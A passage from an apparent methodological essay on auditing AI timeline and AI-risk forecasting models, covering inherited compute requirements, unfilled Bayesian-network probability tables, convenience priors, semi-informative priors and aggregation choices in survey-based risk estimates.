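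The Monte Carlo simulation gave a median of 2043 for full automation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the technical summary on the model's website, gives 2045, and Crox quotes about 2040 for the best-guess run. All three dates depend far more on the inherited compute requirement than on the details that differ between them. When Davidson replaced the requirement's distribution with one centred on 10^31 FLOP, the median moved from 2043 to 2033.

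That result also counts against Alexander's claim, made in defence of the anchors, that differences between horizon lengths hardly register on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. In Davidson's comparison, the Bio Anchors date moves from 2043 to 2062 as the requirement rises from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP, a smaller range than the horizon lengths span. The critics of the anchors had picked an influential input. It has not been blamed for the error because there will be no measured requirement to compare it with until someone trains the AI in question.

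### Correcting the inputs

Crox updated Davidson's model in two ways, and reported their effects separately.

| Change | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's faster growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone give late 2034. The earlier date also depends on the lower requirement, which Crox did not get from Epoch AI. The 2030 figure is Crox's overall headline estimate, the mean of a set of scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. The corrected model gives late 2028.

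The new requirement depends on a guess about how much AI research existing systems could automate. Crox estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 2.5% takes about 5.3. Increasing 10^27 FLOP by 5.3 orders of magnitude gives 2 × 10^32. Crox supports the 2.5% with METR's RE-Bench results and interviews with researchers, but calls it hard to ground empirically and treats 1% to 10% as reasonable.

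This method has one advantage over a biological anchor. If Crox's estimate of present compute is ten times too high, the requirement is too, so the distance between them stays the same. At 12x growth a year, covering that distance of 5.3 orders of magnitude takes 4.9 years, from the end of 2024 to late 2029, before counting any speedup from AI research. The date therefore depends on the growth rate, the 2.5%, and Davidson's guess about the gap, an inherited number that Crox relies on more heavily after removing another.

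The faster algorithmic growth has a similar weakness. Crox kept the returns to software research at 1.25 and raised the growth in research inputs until the model produced a threefold yearly gain:

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

Nobody measured the 2.4x growth in inputs. With returns of 2.5, inputs would need to grow only 1.55x a year to give the same threefold gain. Both settings match the past equally well, but their forecasts differ once AI starts doing the research. Doubling the inputs makes algorithms 2.4 times as efficient under the original setting and 5.7 times as efficient with returns of 2.5. Matching a model to an observed trend is therefore not enough to determine the parameters behind it.

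When Davidson's model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested returns of 2.5, which he considered more consistent with the evidence. He also set the requirement at 3 × 10^29 FLOP and the FLOP gap at 100. With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. Crox's corrected model gives nearly the same date with a requirement almost 700 times higher, because its growth rates are faster, so anyone who compared only the dates would think the two models agreed.

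Like Kokotajlo, a commenter on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's summary of the report, found the default requirement high. The commenter guessed that the middle 70% of safety researchers would put it between 10^29 and 10^33 FLOP. That is one person's impression, but a short elicitation could have tested it.

Bio Anchors also influenced GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of AI's economic effects. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE and Davidson's model both set the compute requirement by Cotra's method. Reusing a method is safer than copying a number because the modeller can apply it to newer data, but dates from the two models are still not independent evidence about how much compute AI needs. Epoch AI advises trusting GATE's broad patterns more than its quantities, which is especially relevant to dates because they depend directly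 on the compute requirement.

### One bad parameter, or a date chosen in advance?

Alexander's explanation assumes that Cotra would have kept the other inputs the same if the rate of algorithmic progress had been right. Some readers doubted this. They suggested that a forecast of AI in the 2030s would have seemed disreputable in 2020, and that Cotra, without meaning to mislead, would have adjusted other inputs until the date looked sensible.

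Cotra's own revision is the best evidence that other defensible versions of the model existed and that some of them gave much earlier dates. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040 after making about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice about this input, because there was only one suitable study. The table of algorithmic rates supports this, since even the fastest rate Cotra had would have brought the date forward by only about five years. The 2022 revision also came before the release of ChatGPT, which did more than anything else to make short timelines respectable.

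The rival explanation would have required either one large adjustment or two smaller ones. With algorithms improving threefold a year and physical compute growing 2.8x a year, keeping the original 21.6 years would take a requirement of about 10^43 FLOP. That is 100,000 times Cotra's median for the longest horizons, and readers would have noticed. If physical compute instead grew 1.8x a year, a requirement of about 10^39 FLOP would give the same date, and neither value would have looked strange in 2020. The rival explanation is therefore possible, but no direct evidence supports it, and speculation about a forecaster's motives is hard to disprove. A dated record of each value, made before the first full run, would have settled the question.

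Another reply to Alexander is that the method was at fault, and correcting a parameter six years later does not fix it. Averaging is useful when several sound methods measure the same thing and their errors are random. Cotra's anchors were competing hypotheses, so their average could be no better than the reasoning that produced them. On this view, the nematodes are a symptom of the flawed method. An estimate of how hard AI is to build should not depend on the nervous systems of worms, even if an equally odd anchor at the other end cancels out the effect.

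This is a good objection to the compute requirement, which Kokotajlo and Crox both replaced while keeping the rest of the framework. It is less convincing about algorithmic progress. Cotra used an ordinary method there, extrapolating a measured trend, but went wrong because the trend came from an unrepresentative task.

The same critic disputes Alexander's claim that AI has had no paradigm change since 2020. From about 2024, developers made large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which weakened the link between capability and training compute. Others responded that longer reasoning soon becomes expensive, and that its effect is small compared with the many orders of magnitude gained from training. Both sides could be right about the size of the effect, but a compute model still has to account for it. If the model counts only training compute, the gains from longer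 reasoning will look like faster algorithmic progress.

### Current values for the growth rates

There is now a serious alternative to the threefold rate that Alexander and Crox used. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* still describes models as becoming about three times cheaper to develop each year, but in December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with Alexander's 3.6x for physical compute, effective compute would grow almost 22x a year and increase by twelve orders of magnitude in nine years instead of 11.7.

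Before using the sixfold rate, a modeller should check which models the estimate compares. Some developers make up for inefficient algorithms with a lot of compute, as many people believe happened with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. An estimate that starts from such a model will show very fast progress, because later models reach the same capability with far less compute. An estimate that compares only the most efficient models of each year will be lower. Both are legitimate measurements, but neither is exactly the rate at which frontier developers improve, which is the rate needed to forecast the largest training runs.

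The figures for physical compute are uncertain too. Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.6x growth a year, but Crox notes in *Takeoff speeds update* that its separate estimates of growth in spending (2.6x a year) and in computing per dollar (35% a year) together give only 3.5x. The 35% estimate also changes with the years it covers. If algorithms add a threefold gain each year, effective compute grows by twelve orders of magnitude in 11.7 years at the 3.5x rate and in 10.5 years at the 4.6x rate.

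Algorithmic progress and physical compute are also linked, because researchers calculate algorithmic efficiency from estimates of training compute. Overestimating training compute by a constant factor does not change the measured rate of progress, but if the overestimate has grown with each new model, algorithms have improved faster than the published rate and physical compute has grown more slowly. A modeller who revises one input should therefore revise the other from the same data, and record in the inventory that the two were not measured separately.

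## Checking conditional probability tables that nobody filled in

A Bayesian network needs many more numbers than a compute model, and its software may fill in missing ones with values nobody chose. Each node in the network's diagram is a variable, such as whether a company deploys an unsafe AI system, and has its own conditional probability table. The arrows between nodes run from cause to effect and must not form a loop. The program calculates the probability of a complete outcome by multiplying one entry from each table.

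The manual *How to use the Bayes Net Toolbox* uses a standard teaching example, a network of four yes-or-no variables. Clouds affect whether it rains and whether someone turns on the sprinkler, and rain or the sprinkler can make the grass wet. Specifying the 16 possible outcomes directly would take 15 probabilities, but the network needs only nine: one for clouds, two each for rain and the sprinkler, and four for the grass. The network also lets users infer causes from effects. If the grass is wet, there is a 43% chance that the sprinkler was on, but this falls to 19% if it also rained, because the rain already explains the wet grass.

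These savings depend on each node having few direct causes. A yes-or-no event with n yes-or-no causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities. At one minute per question, an expert would spend about 17 hours on an event with ten causes. Tables grow even faster when variables have more than two states. *Building and Eliciting Node Probability Tables*, a chapter in Fenton and Neil's textbook on Bayesian networks, starts with a 36-cell table for the water level at the end of a day. Dividing water level and rainfall into finer categories and adding one more cause increases the table to 1,250 cells.

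### What the software does with an empty table

Fenton and Neil use a program called AgenaRisk, which puts 1.0 in all 36 cells of the new water-level table. Once these weights are scaled to add up to 1, each of the three possible levels has a probability of one third. The chapter tells readers to replace the 1.0s, but the table looks complete even if they don't.

Hugin, another program, accepts numbers that do not sum to 1 and treats them as probabilities when the model runs, according to Uusitalo's *Intro to Hugin with exercises* (2006). This can change a number that someone did enter. If a modeller types 0.6 for "yes" and leaves a 1 next to "no", scaling the pair to sum to 1 changes the 0.6 to 0.375.

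The Bayes Net Toolbox fills an unspecified table with random probabilities. Its manual advises users who want repeatable results to fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator. With a fixed seed, the random table is the same in every run, so the output looks stable. An auditor should change the seed and check whether the headline output changes too.

Netica is safer in this respect, at least when a modeller runs it from the programming language R. Almond's *R interface to Netica(R) Bayesian Network Engine* (2024) explains that a new node has no table. The function HasNodeTable reports whether a table exists and whether it is complete, which is worth checking because a network loaded from a file may have gaps. But Netica also lets the modeller fill many rows at once with a wildcard. When someone reads the table back, the program lists every row separately, so a single entry can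 look like dozens of separate judgments.

In the Python library pgmpy, the modeller writes each table in code and can then run check_model. This raises an error if the model is invalid, according to the documentation on Tessl. But a table full of 0.5s is mathematically valid, so no test of this kind can detect that nobody chose the values.

*Custom discrete probabilities*, a page of the manual for the commercial modelling program Analytica, tells users to enter a probability in every cell and make each set add up to 1. A cell can also contain a formula, as Analytica's *ProbTable* page explains, so an auditor has to trace any formula back to the variables it uses.

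In GeNIe, drawing an arrow from one node to another gives the second node a table to fill in. In GeNIe or any other program, the quickest way to find out what a new table contains is to link two yes-or-no nodes, enter nothing, and calculate the probability of the second. A result of 50% means the program fills tables evenly. If the result changes from run to run, the values are random. An error message means the program doesn't supply default values.

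For a finished model, the auditor should export every table and look for rows that split the probability exactly evenly, long blocks of identical rows, and rows that someone added along with a new cause. Adding a yes-or-no cause to a table with eight rows creates eight more, and the auditor needs to find out where their values came from. Some of the flagged rows will be real judgments, since an expert may well think that a chance is 50%. The inventory therefore needs a provenance class for each row, because a single class for the whole table would hide the rows whose values nobody elicited.

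### Three causes and two answers

Suppose an event has three independent causes, each with a probability of 0.3. The team asks an expert about only two of the eight rows in the event's conditional probability table. The expert puts the event's probability at 0.01 if no cause is present and 0.6 if all three are. The software has set the other six rows to its default of 0.5.

| Causes present | Rows | Chance of this case | Probability of the event | Contribution to the headline |
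|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.343 | 0.01 (elicited) | 0.003 |
| One | 3 | 0.441 | 0.5 (default) | 0.221 |
| Two | 3 | 0.189 | 0.5 (default) | 0.095 |
| All three | 1 | 0.027 | 0.6 (elicited) | 0.016 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | | 0.335 |

The headline probability is 0.33, and 94% of it comes from the six rows that nobody filled in. If those rows were set to 0.1 instead, the headline probability would be 0.08. Setting them all to 0 and then all to 1 gives a range of 0.02 to 0.65. The expert could narrow this range without giving any more numbers, by agreeing that an extra cause never makes the event less likely. The six values would then have to lie between 0.01 and 0.6, and the headline probability between 0.03 and 0.40.

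The table also shows which question to ask next. Changing a row's value changes the headline result in proportion to the probability of that row's combination of causes. Each row with one cause has a probability of 14.7%, and each row with two has a probability of 6.3%, so the three one-cause rows account for 70% of the gap. The combinations nobody answered have a total probability of 63%. Modellers can calculate this total for any node and publish it next to the result.

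Default rows can account for much of the headline probability even when their total probability is small. If each cause has a probability of 0.01, the six default rows cover 3% of cases but contribute 60% of the headline, which is about 2.5%. Replacing the 0.5s with 0.1s would cut the headline to 1.3%.

### Filling the gaps with a formula

Modellers who know that they cannot ask about every row often use a formula to calculate the whole table from a few answers. The most common is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause can produce the event by itself and sometimes fails to, and that these failures are independent of one another. A "leak" term covers causes that the model leaves out. If pᵢ is the probability that cause i would produce the event, then

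P(event) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with one factor for each cause that is present. A node with seven causes then needs eight numbers instead of 128.

In the example, the leak is 0.01, the expert's answer for the row with no causes present. If the three causes are equally strong, each needs a p of about 0.26 for the probability to be 0.6 when all three are present. The formula then gives 0.27 for one cause and 0.46 for two.

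The noisy-OR suits separate routes to the same harm, such as three unrelated ways for a model's weights to leak, but not causes that work only together. An attacker who needs a capable model, access to the target and a motive cannot succeed with only one of them, yet the noisy-OR would still assign that attacker a fair chance of success.

Interpolation fills the missing rows with values between the known ones. A straight line from 0.01 to 0.6 assumes that each extra cause adds the same amount of probability, and gives 0.21 for one cause and 0.40 for two. Interpolating the log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for an event with probability p, assumes that each extra cause multiplies the odds by the same factor, and gives 0.05 and 0.22. Both methods also assume that only the number of causes matters, not which ones they are.

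| How the six rows get their values | One cause | Two causes | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software default | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Noisy-OR, equal causes | 0.27 | 0.46 | 22% |
| Straight-line interpolation | 0.21 | 0.40 | 19% |
| Log-odds interpolation | 0.05 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Event needs all three causes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3% |

Every row of this table agrees with both of the expert's answers, yet the highest headline result is about 13 times the lowest. The choice of formula is therefore a judgment that belongs in the inventory, even though the formula's decimals look more plausible than the obvious defaults they replace. Asking the expert one more question, about the chance of the event when only one cause is present, would rule out most of these options.

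Ranked nodes are a shortcut for variables with ordered states, such as "very low" to "very high". The modeller places the states at equal intervals on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program centres the effect on a weighted average of its causes, with some spread around it. If the effect and its three causes each have five states, the full table has 625 cells, while the shortcut needs three weights and one number for the spread.

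A weighted average assumes that the steps between states are equal and that strength in one cause makes up for weakness in another. For example, if a company's software defences are very high (0.9) and its staff training is very low (0.1), an equally weighted average gives medium security (0.5). But an attacker would target the staff, so a formula that gives more weight to the lowest value would be better.

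### Three AI projects and their numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, set out to map the debate about AI catastrophe as a network. In 2021 the team published the structure, with nodes for hypotheses and disagreements and arrows showing which affected the probability of others. The team planned to elicit values from experts, but described this work as still largely in the planning phase. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates". The 2021 map had no headline probability that default values could distort.

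*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Meyer, lists structured expert interviews among the ways MTAIR gathered its probabilities. That chapter could mislead an auditor into classing the values as elicited, although the project itself reported in 2021 that elicitation had not yet happened.

MTAIR's successor, a 2023 model built in Analytica, does produce a number. Its core is Carlsmith's six-step chain, which avoids large tables because each step depends only on the one before. Each step's table still has a row for when the previous step fails, and the chain sets that row to zero. That zero follows from the question Carlsmith asked, but it means the model's core leaves out catastrophes that happen by another route.

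Users can enter their own estimates for the six steps or select those of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median result is 9.15%. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown, and for them the model shows "Null" instead of a probability. This is good practice, because filling their gaps with 0.5 would have attributed to them a forecast they never made.

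The model then combines this chain with "outside views", such as the track record of past predictions of extinction. This part of the model is less well sourced. The builders call their two outside-view methods simplistic and ask users to choose the weights themselves. The model does have default weights, but participants in a later workshop thought these underweighted the outside views and suggested weighting the two sides equally.

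Suppose the model takes a simple weighted average, the chain gives 9.15%, and the outside views give 2%. Counting the chain three times as heavily as the outside views gives 7.4%, and equal weights give 5.6%. The difference is modest, and the builders did not present any one combined figure as their forecast, so there is no evidence that default weights drove a conclusion. The sliders are a bigger risk for a careless reader, because the builders' introduction to the model shows an example setting that gives 0.37%, about a twenty-fifth of the reviewers' median.

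Some outside-view considerations appear in the diagram as hatched nodes with dashed arrows. These nodes are there for the user to think about and do not enter the calculation, so they need no tables. An auditor who counted every node would overestimate how much evidence the model combines.

Meyer's own project, AMTAIR, tries to automate this work. A language model extracts an argument's causal structure, then assigns the probabilities in a separate stage. Meyer adopted the two stages after the first attempts failed. In those attempts, about half the nodes were subtly wrong, repeated runs gave different structures, and the probabilities had no visible relation to the text.

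Some of AMTAIR's probabilities are inherited parameters, meaning numbers that the original author wrote down, and others are translated from words. Meyer's method turns "very likely" into 0.85, with some uncertainty, and Meyer cites research that people usually mean 0.8 to 0.9 by "highly likely". In a chain of six "highly likely" steps, 0.8 gives an overall probability of 26% and 0.9 gives 53%. The original author chose neither figure, so the inventory should record these values as guesses by whoever chose the translation.

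Written arguments also leave out most of a conditional probability table. An author may explain why misaligned systems would seek power if companies deployed them, but never discuss the other combinations of causes. A tool that extracts the table from the text then has to infer the missing rows, ask someone for them, or leave them blank, and its output should show which it did.

Errors can enter even when the source gives explicit numbers, as Meyer's chapter shows. The main text lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument that multiply to 6.4%, while the footnotes list a different six that multiply to 4.5%. The chapter gives a total of about 5% for both, and neither set matches Carlsmith's original six. The total barely changes, but anyone who reused the probability for a single step could be badly wrong.

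The chapter also has a sample entry that illustrates the project's file format. It gives existential catastrophe a probability of 5%. But it also gives human disempowerment a probability of 20%, and catastrophe a probability of 95% if disempowerment happens and 0.1% if it does not:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.19

The table therefore implies 19%. This is a sample rather than a forecast, but readers can use the same sum to find contradictions in a real network wherever someone has entered both a table and an overall probability. Meyer's *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), the full thesis, acknowledges that extraction "remains imperfect" and that its validation is preliminary.

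### When rough numbers are good enough

There is good evidence that some networks work well with imprecise probabilities. In 1996 Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues tested networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. They changed the rule for turning verbal frequencies into numbers, added random noise to the probabilities, and reduced four levels of severity to "present" or "absent". Even large changes made the diagnoses only modestly worse. On this evidence, a team building a diagnostic network should spend more time on its structure than on getting the probabilities right to two decimal places.

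The three-cause example helps to explain this result, and also why it may not apply to a forecast. Changing the six default rows from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the headline probability from 33% to 8%. If the event has already happened, the same change moves the probability that the first cause was present only from 46% to 53%. Diagnosis involves comparing explanations, so an error that affects all of them in the same way largely cancels out, but a forecast involves no such comparison, so the error remains.

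Most headline outputs in AI risk are forecasts. Analytica's Monte Carlo method does not work backwards from evidence, so a model built with it has to rely on its tables. The absolute probability matters even more when a decision depends on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to help judge when AI makes cyber risk intolerable, with probabilities drawn from benchmarks, red-team exercises and other evaluations. These evaluations would help with the rows that someone can test, but a default elsewhere in the network could still push the result over a threshold.

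Random noise is also a less severe test than a software default. The medical networks started from informed values, and errors in different directions partly cancel. In the three-cause example, independent errors of about 0.1 in each of the six rows would typically move the headline figure by about 3 percentage points. If all six rows were too high by 0.1, it would move by more than 6 points. When the event is rare in every row, defaults of 0.5 are all too high, so adding more rows does not average the error away.

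We can calculate the most that one table's defaults could distort a result. Replacing a default of 0.5 with 0.1 multiplies the probability of each complete outcome that uses the default by 0.2 if the event happens and by 1.8 if it does not. Outcomes that use elicited rows keep the same probability. The odds of anything the network calculates can therefore change by a factor of at most 1.8 / 0.2 = 9, however many rows of the table had the default. In a diagnosis, twenty test results may favour one disease by a factor of thousands, so a ninefold error rarely changes the answer. But if a model's headline probability of catastrophe is 1%, a change in the odds of up to ninefold in either direction could put it anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%.

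## Checking priors chosen for convenience

When an expert gives two answers that define a range, a modeler can fit a standard curve to them to fill in the whole distribution. The range is elicited, but the curve is a prior chosen for convenience, and it can change the model's headline output as much as the range does.

Suppose an expert says that an AI able to do a certain job will need between 1 and 1,000,000 times as much effective compute as today's best. A uniform distribution makes every multiple in that range equally likely, while a log-uniform distribution assigns the same probability to multiples between 1 and 10 as to those between 100,000 and 1,000,000.

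| | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a value below 100 | 0.01% | 33% |
| Chance of a value above 100,000 | 90% | 17% |
| Median | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean | 500,000 | 72,000 |

The uniform curve gives almost no probability to the low values that the expert deliberately included. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the median date is 5.7 years away with the uniform curve and 3 years away with the log-uniform curve. The log-uniform curve usually suits a range this wide, but it is an assumption. The modeller can check it by asking the expert whether a value below 1,000 is as likely as a value above it.

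The effect of a uniform prior also depends on which quantity the modeller applies it to. If a doubling time is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 10 months, its median is 6 months, and ten doublings at that pace take 60 months. The same range expressed as a growth rate is 1.2 to 6 doublings a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the median is 3.6 doublings a year, and ten doublings at that pace take about 33 months. Both priors look neutral, but the times calculated from their medians differ by more than two years.

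### What the common shapes add

A lognormal curve adds a long upper tail with no limit. Whether this matters depends on the headline output. In the first section's example of an expert's estimate of yearly attacks, the mean is about 27 with a lognormal curve and 25 with a log-uniform one. The choice would therefore hardly change an estimate of average losses, but only the lognormal curve allows for an extreme year.

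A triangular distribution gives zero probability to values outside its endpoints. If an expert gives an 80% interval, the true value should fall outside it one time in five, so using the ends of that interval as the endpoints rules those cases out. The distribution also makes values near the endpoints unlikely. With the peak in the middle, the chance of landing in the top fifth of the range is 8%, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution.

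Triangular priors affect the late tail of Kwa's timelines model, where late dates require high values of two parameters at once. If the parameters are independent and both triangles peak in the middle, the chance that both parameters land in the top fifth of their ranges is 0.6%, compared with 4% under uniform priors. The triangular shape therefore makes late dates look even rarer than the independence assumption does by itself.

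A point value is the most extreme shape, because it adds complete certainty.

### The chance of success on the first try

Some priors contain a strong claim that is easy to miss. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. The estimate used little more than the growth of research inputs and the fact that nobody had built AGI yet, and it deliberately ignored how capable AI had become.

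The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, it assumes every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Counting 64 failed years from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036.

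But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, ranging from 83% with two-year trials to 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson's remedy was to make the first-trial probability an explicit input. If it is 1/N, and n trials have already failed, the chance of success within the next m trials is

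m / (N + n + m − 1)

This version uses one "virtual success", a setting that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred values of N from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as the central choice, based on loosely comparable cases, including technologies that a serious research field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and mathematical conjectures.

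The start date determines how many failures count. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, with one trial per calendar year.

| Start date | First trial 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles Laplace's result but makes no visible difference when the first-trial probability is 1/1,000. A modeller who tested the start date at only one first-trial probability could conclude either that it matters a great deal or not at all.

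The bottom row gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the computer age. Davidson corrected for this by giving less weight to years with fewer people, less economic growth or less technological progress. That left between 139 and 220 trials before 1956 instead of nearly 7,000, and brought the result for 1/300 back to about 3%.

Changing the definition of a trial has a larger effect on the central estimate.

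| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the most compute used to develop one AI | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Research effort and computing power were both growing quickly, so there are many more trials before 2036 under the last two definitions. Davidson combined all three, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

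Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) correctly warns that the framework depends very heavily on the first-trial probability, but misstates Davidson's best guess for it as 4%. His best guess was 1/300, or 0.33%, which implies a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Using 4% as the first-trial probability would raise that chance to about 15%.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the first-trial probability altogether, arguing that no clear-cut first trial exists and that it could not have a sensible probability. Davidson had argued that the trials need not be real events, because they are only a way to generate a distribution over the total effort required. To test a distribution with a different shape, Davidson modelled AGI as several independent achievements that must all happen, and kept the chance of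 success in the first 100 years the same. The central estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

That modest change supports Davidson's view that the inputs matter more than the curve. It does not resolve the commenter's objection to the first-trial probability, because that probability still depends on a subjective choice of comparisons. Davidson came to distrust priors chosen mainly for simplicity or symmetry, and recommended basing them on several comparable cases wherever possible.

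### Distributions in Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith estimates AI risk by multiplying six probabilities, each given as a single number. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates replaced those numbers with distributions and got a headline risk of 1.6%. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had put the risk at about 15%.

The data came from a 2022 survey of 42 readers of three online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's steps to catastrophes from out-of-control AI, assumed that someone builds AGI, and dropped the 2070 deadline. For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, the model drew one person's answer separately for each question, then multiplied the answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

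The 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, the modeller converts each forecast to odds, averages their logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. A forecast of one in a million pulls this average down sharply but barely affects the ordinary mean, which was 9.7% for the same 5,000 forecasts.

Bates contrasted the 1.6% with 18.7%, which comes from averaging the answers to each question by the same geometric method and then multiplying. With the ordinary mean and independent draws, the order makes no difference, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Replacing each average answer with a distribution then cannot lower the mean, so the fall to 1.6% depends on the choice of average as well as on the uncertainty.

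The strongest criticism in the discussion of the essay concerned correlated answers. One commenter imagined two forecasters, one who gives 10% at every step and one who gives 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the model instead draws each step's answer independently from the two forecasters, the mean falls to 2.6% and the median to 0.1%. Most of the resulting forecasts combine low probabilities for some steps with high probabilities for others, which neither forecaster does.

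In reply, Bates calculated the results with each respondent's six answers kept together.

| | Answers mixed independently | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Missing answers make the comparison approximate. Bates considered the difference tolerable given how uncertain the subject is, and it is much smaller than the difference between the two averages. Still, assuming independence lowered the mean risk by almost half.

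A few extreme answers also had a large effect. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Other critics objected to modeling catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen. In such a model, one low answer is enough to make the overall probability low, whereas a model with several independent routes to catastrophe would be more sensitive to high answers.

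### The mean, the median and the decision

If the simulated forecasts describe worlds we might be in, the overall probability of catastrophe is their ordinary mean. For example, if a fair coin decides whether the risk is 1% or 99%, a fair bet on catastrophe has to use 50%. Another commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the mean (0.076 × 0.35), which is more than the headline estimate of 1.6%.

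Supporters of the geometric mean of odds replied that it has a good record for combining forecasts from different people. That record supports using it when the forecasters are rough equals who have considered the same question, but not for averaging over possible worlds. The essay appears to be averaging over possible worlds, since it refers to low-risk and high-risk worlds.

The median risk was just under 3%, so most simulated worlds had a low risk. But if a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth in every world, its expected benefit depends on the mean. A planner who used the median instead would estimate less than a third of that benefit.

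Bates was right that a planner also needs the distribution when research could reveal whether the risk is high or low. A homeowner whose yearly chance of an electrical fire is either 1% or 50%, depending on who did the wiring, should find out who did it before deciding what to do. The survey is of limited help here because it asked for single probabilities. Someone who thinks the outcome is a coin toss and someone who thinks AI is either very safe or very dangerous could both have answered 50%.

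### Changing the structure instead

A follow-up by the same author kept the survey but changed the chain into a race. Each simulation drew dates for an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe and a complete solution to alignment (the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend), and whichever came first decided the outcome. The step probabilities stayed fixed at their means so that any change would come from the new structure. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

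Using only the median dates would always have put catastrophe before a solution to alignment, because the median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and using single dates leaves out their view.

The new structure also makes assumptions for convenience. It treats alignment as one event that reduces the risk to zero, and it draws the catastrophe and alignment dates separately. People who expect AI to advance quickly may expect both events early, so combining one person's catastrophe date with another's alignment date could put the events in an order that few respondents expect. Some of the probability also moved to other disasters, so the fall of about a third overstates how much humanity's prospects improved.

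### A stopgap for missing mechanisms

A convenience prior can be useful if the modeller says what it stands in for. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, adjusted its predictions of takeoff length, the time from the automated coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research and chip production, and Halstead thought this effect would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

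Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two years, five years or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case real research has delays that the model omits.

We can calculate what the cap does without running the model. It doesn't affect takeoffs of under two years, and it halves the probability of any takeoff longer than five years. If such takeoffs originally had a 40% chance, they would still have a 20% chance, which seems high for something Halstead called quite unlikely.

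Using only four values for the cap matters little. A smooth log-uniform cap between 1 and 20 years would multiply the chance of a takeoff longer than five years by 0.46 instead of 0.5. The weight on long or infinite caps matters more. If only a tenth of the caps were longer than five years, the 40% would fall to 4%. The inventory counts Halstead's cap as a guess because a named person gave a reason for it, but the cap's equal weights are a convenience prior that the next version could replace with a model of chip production.

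### Rerunning the model with other shapes

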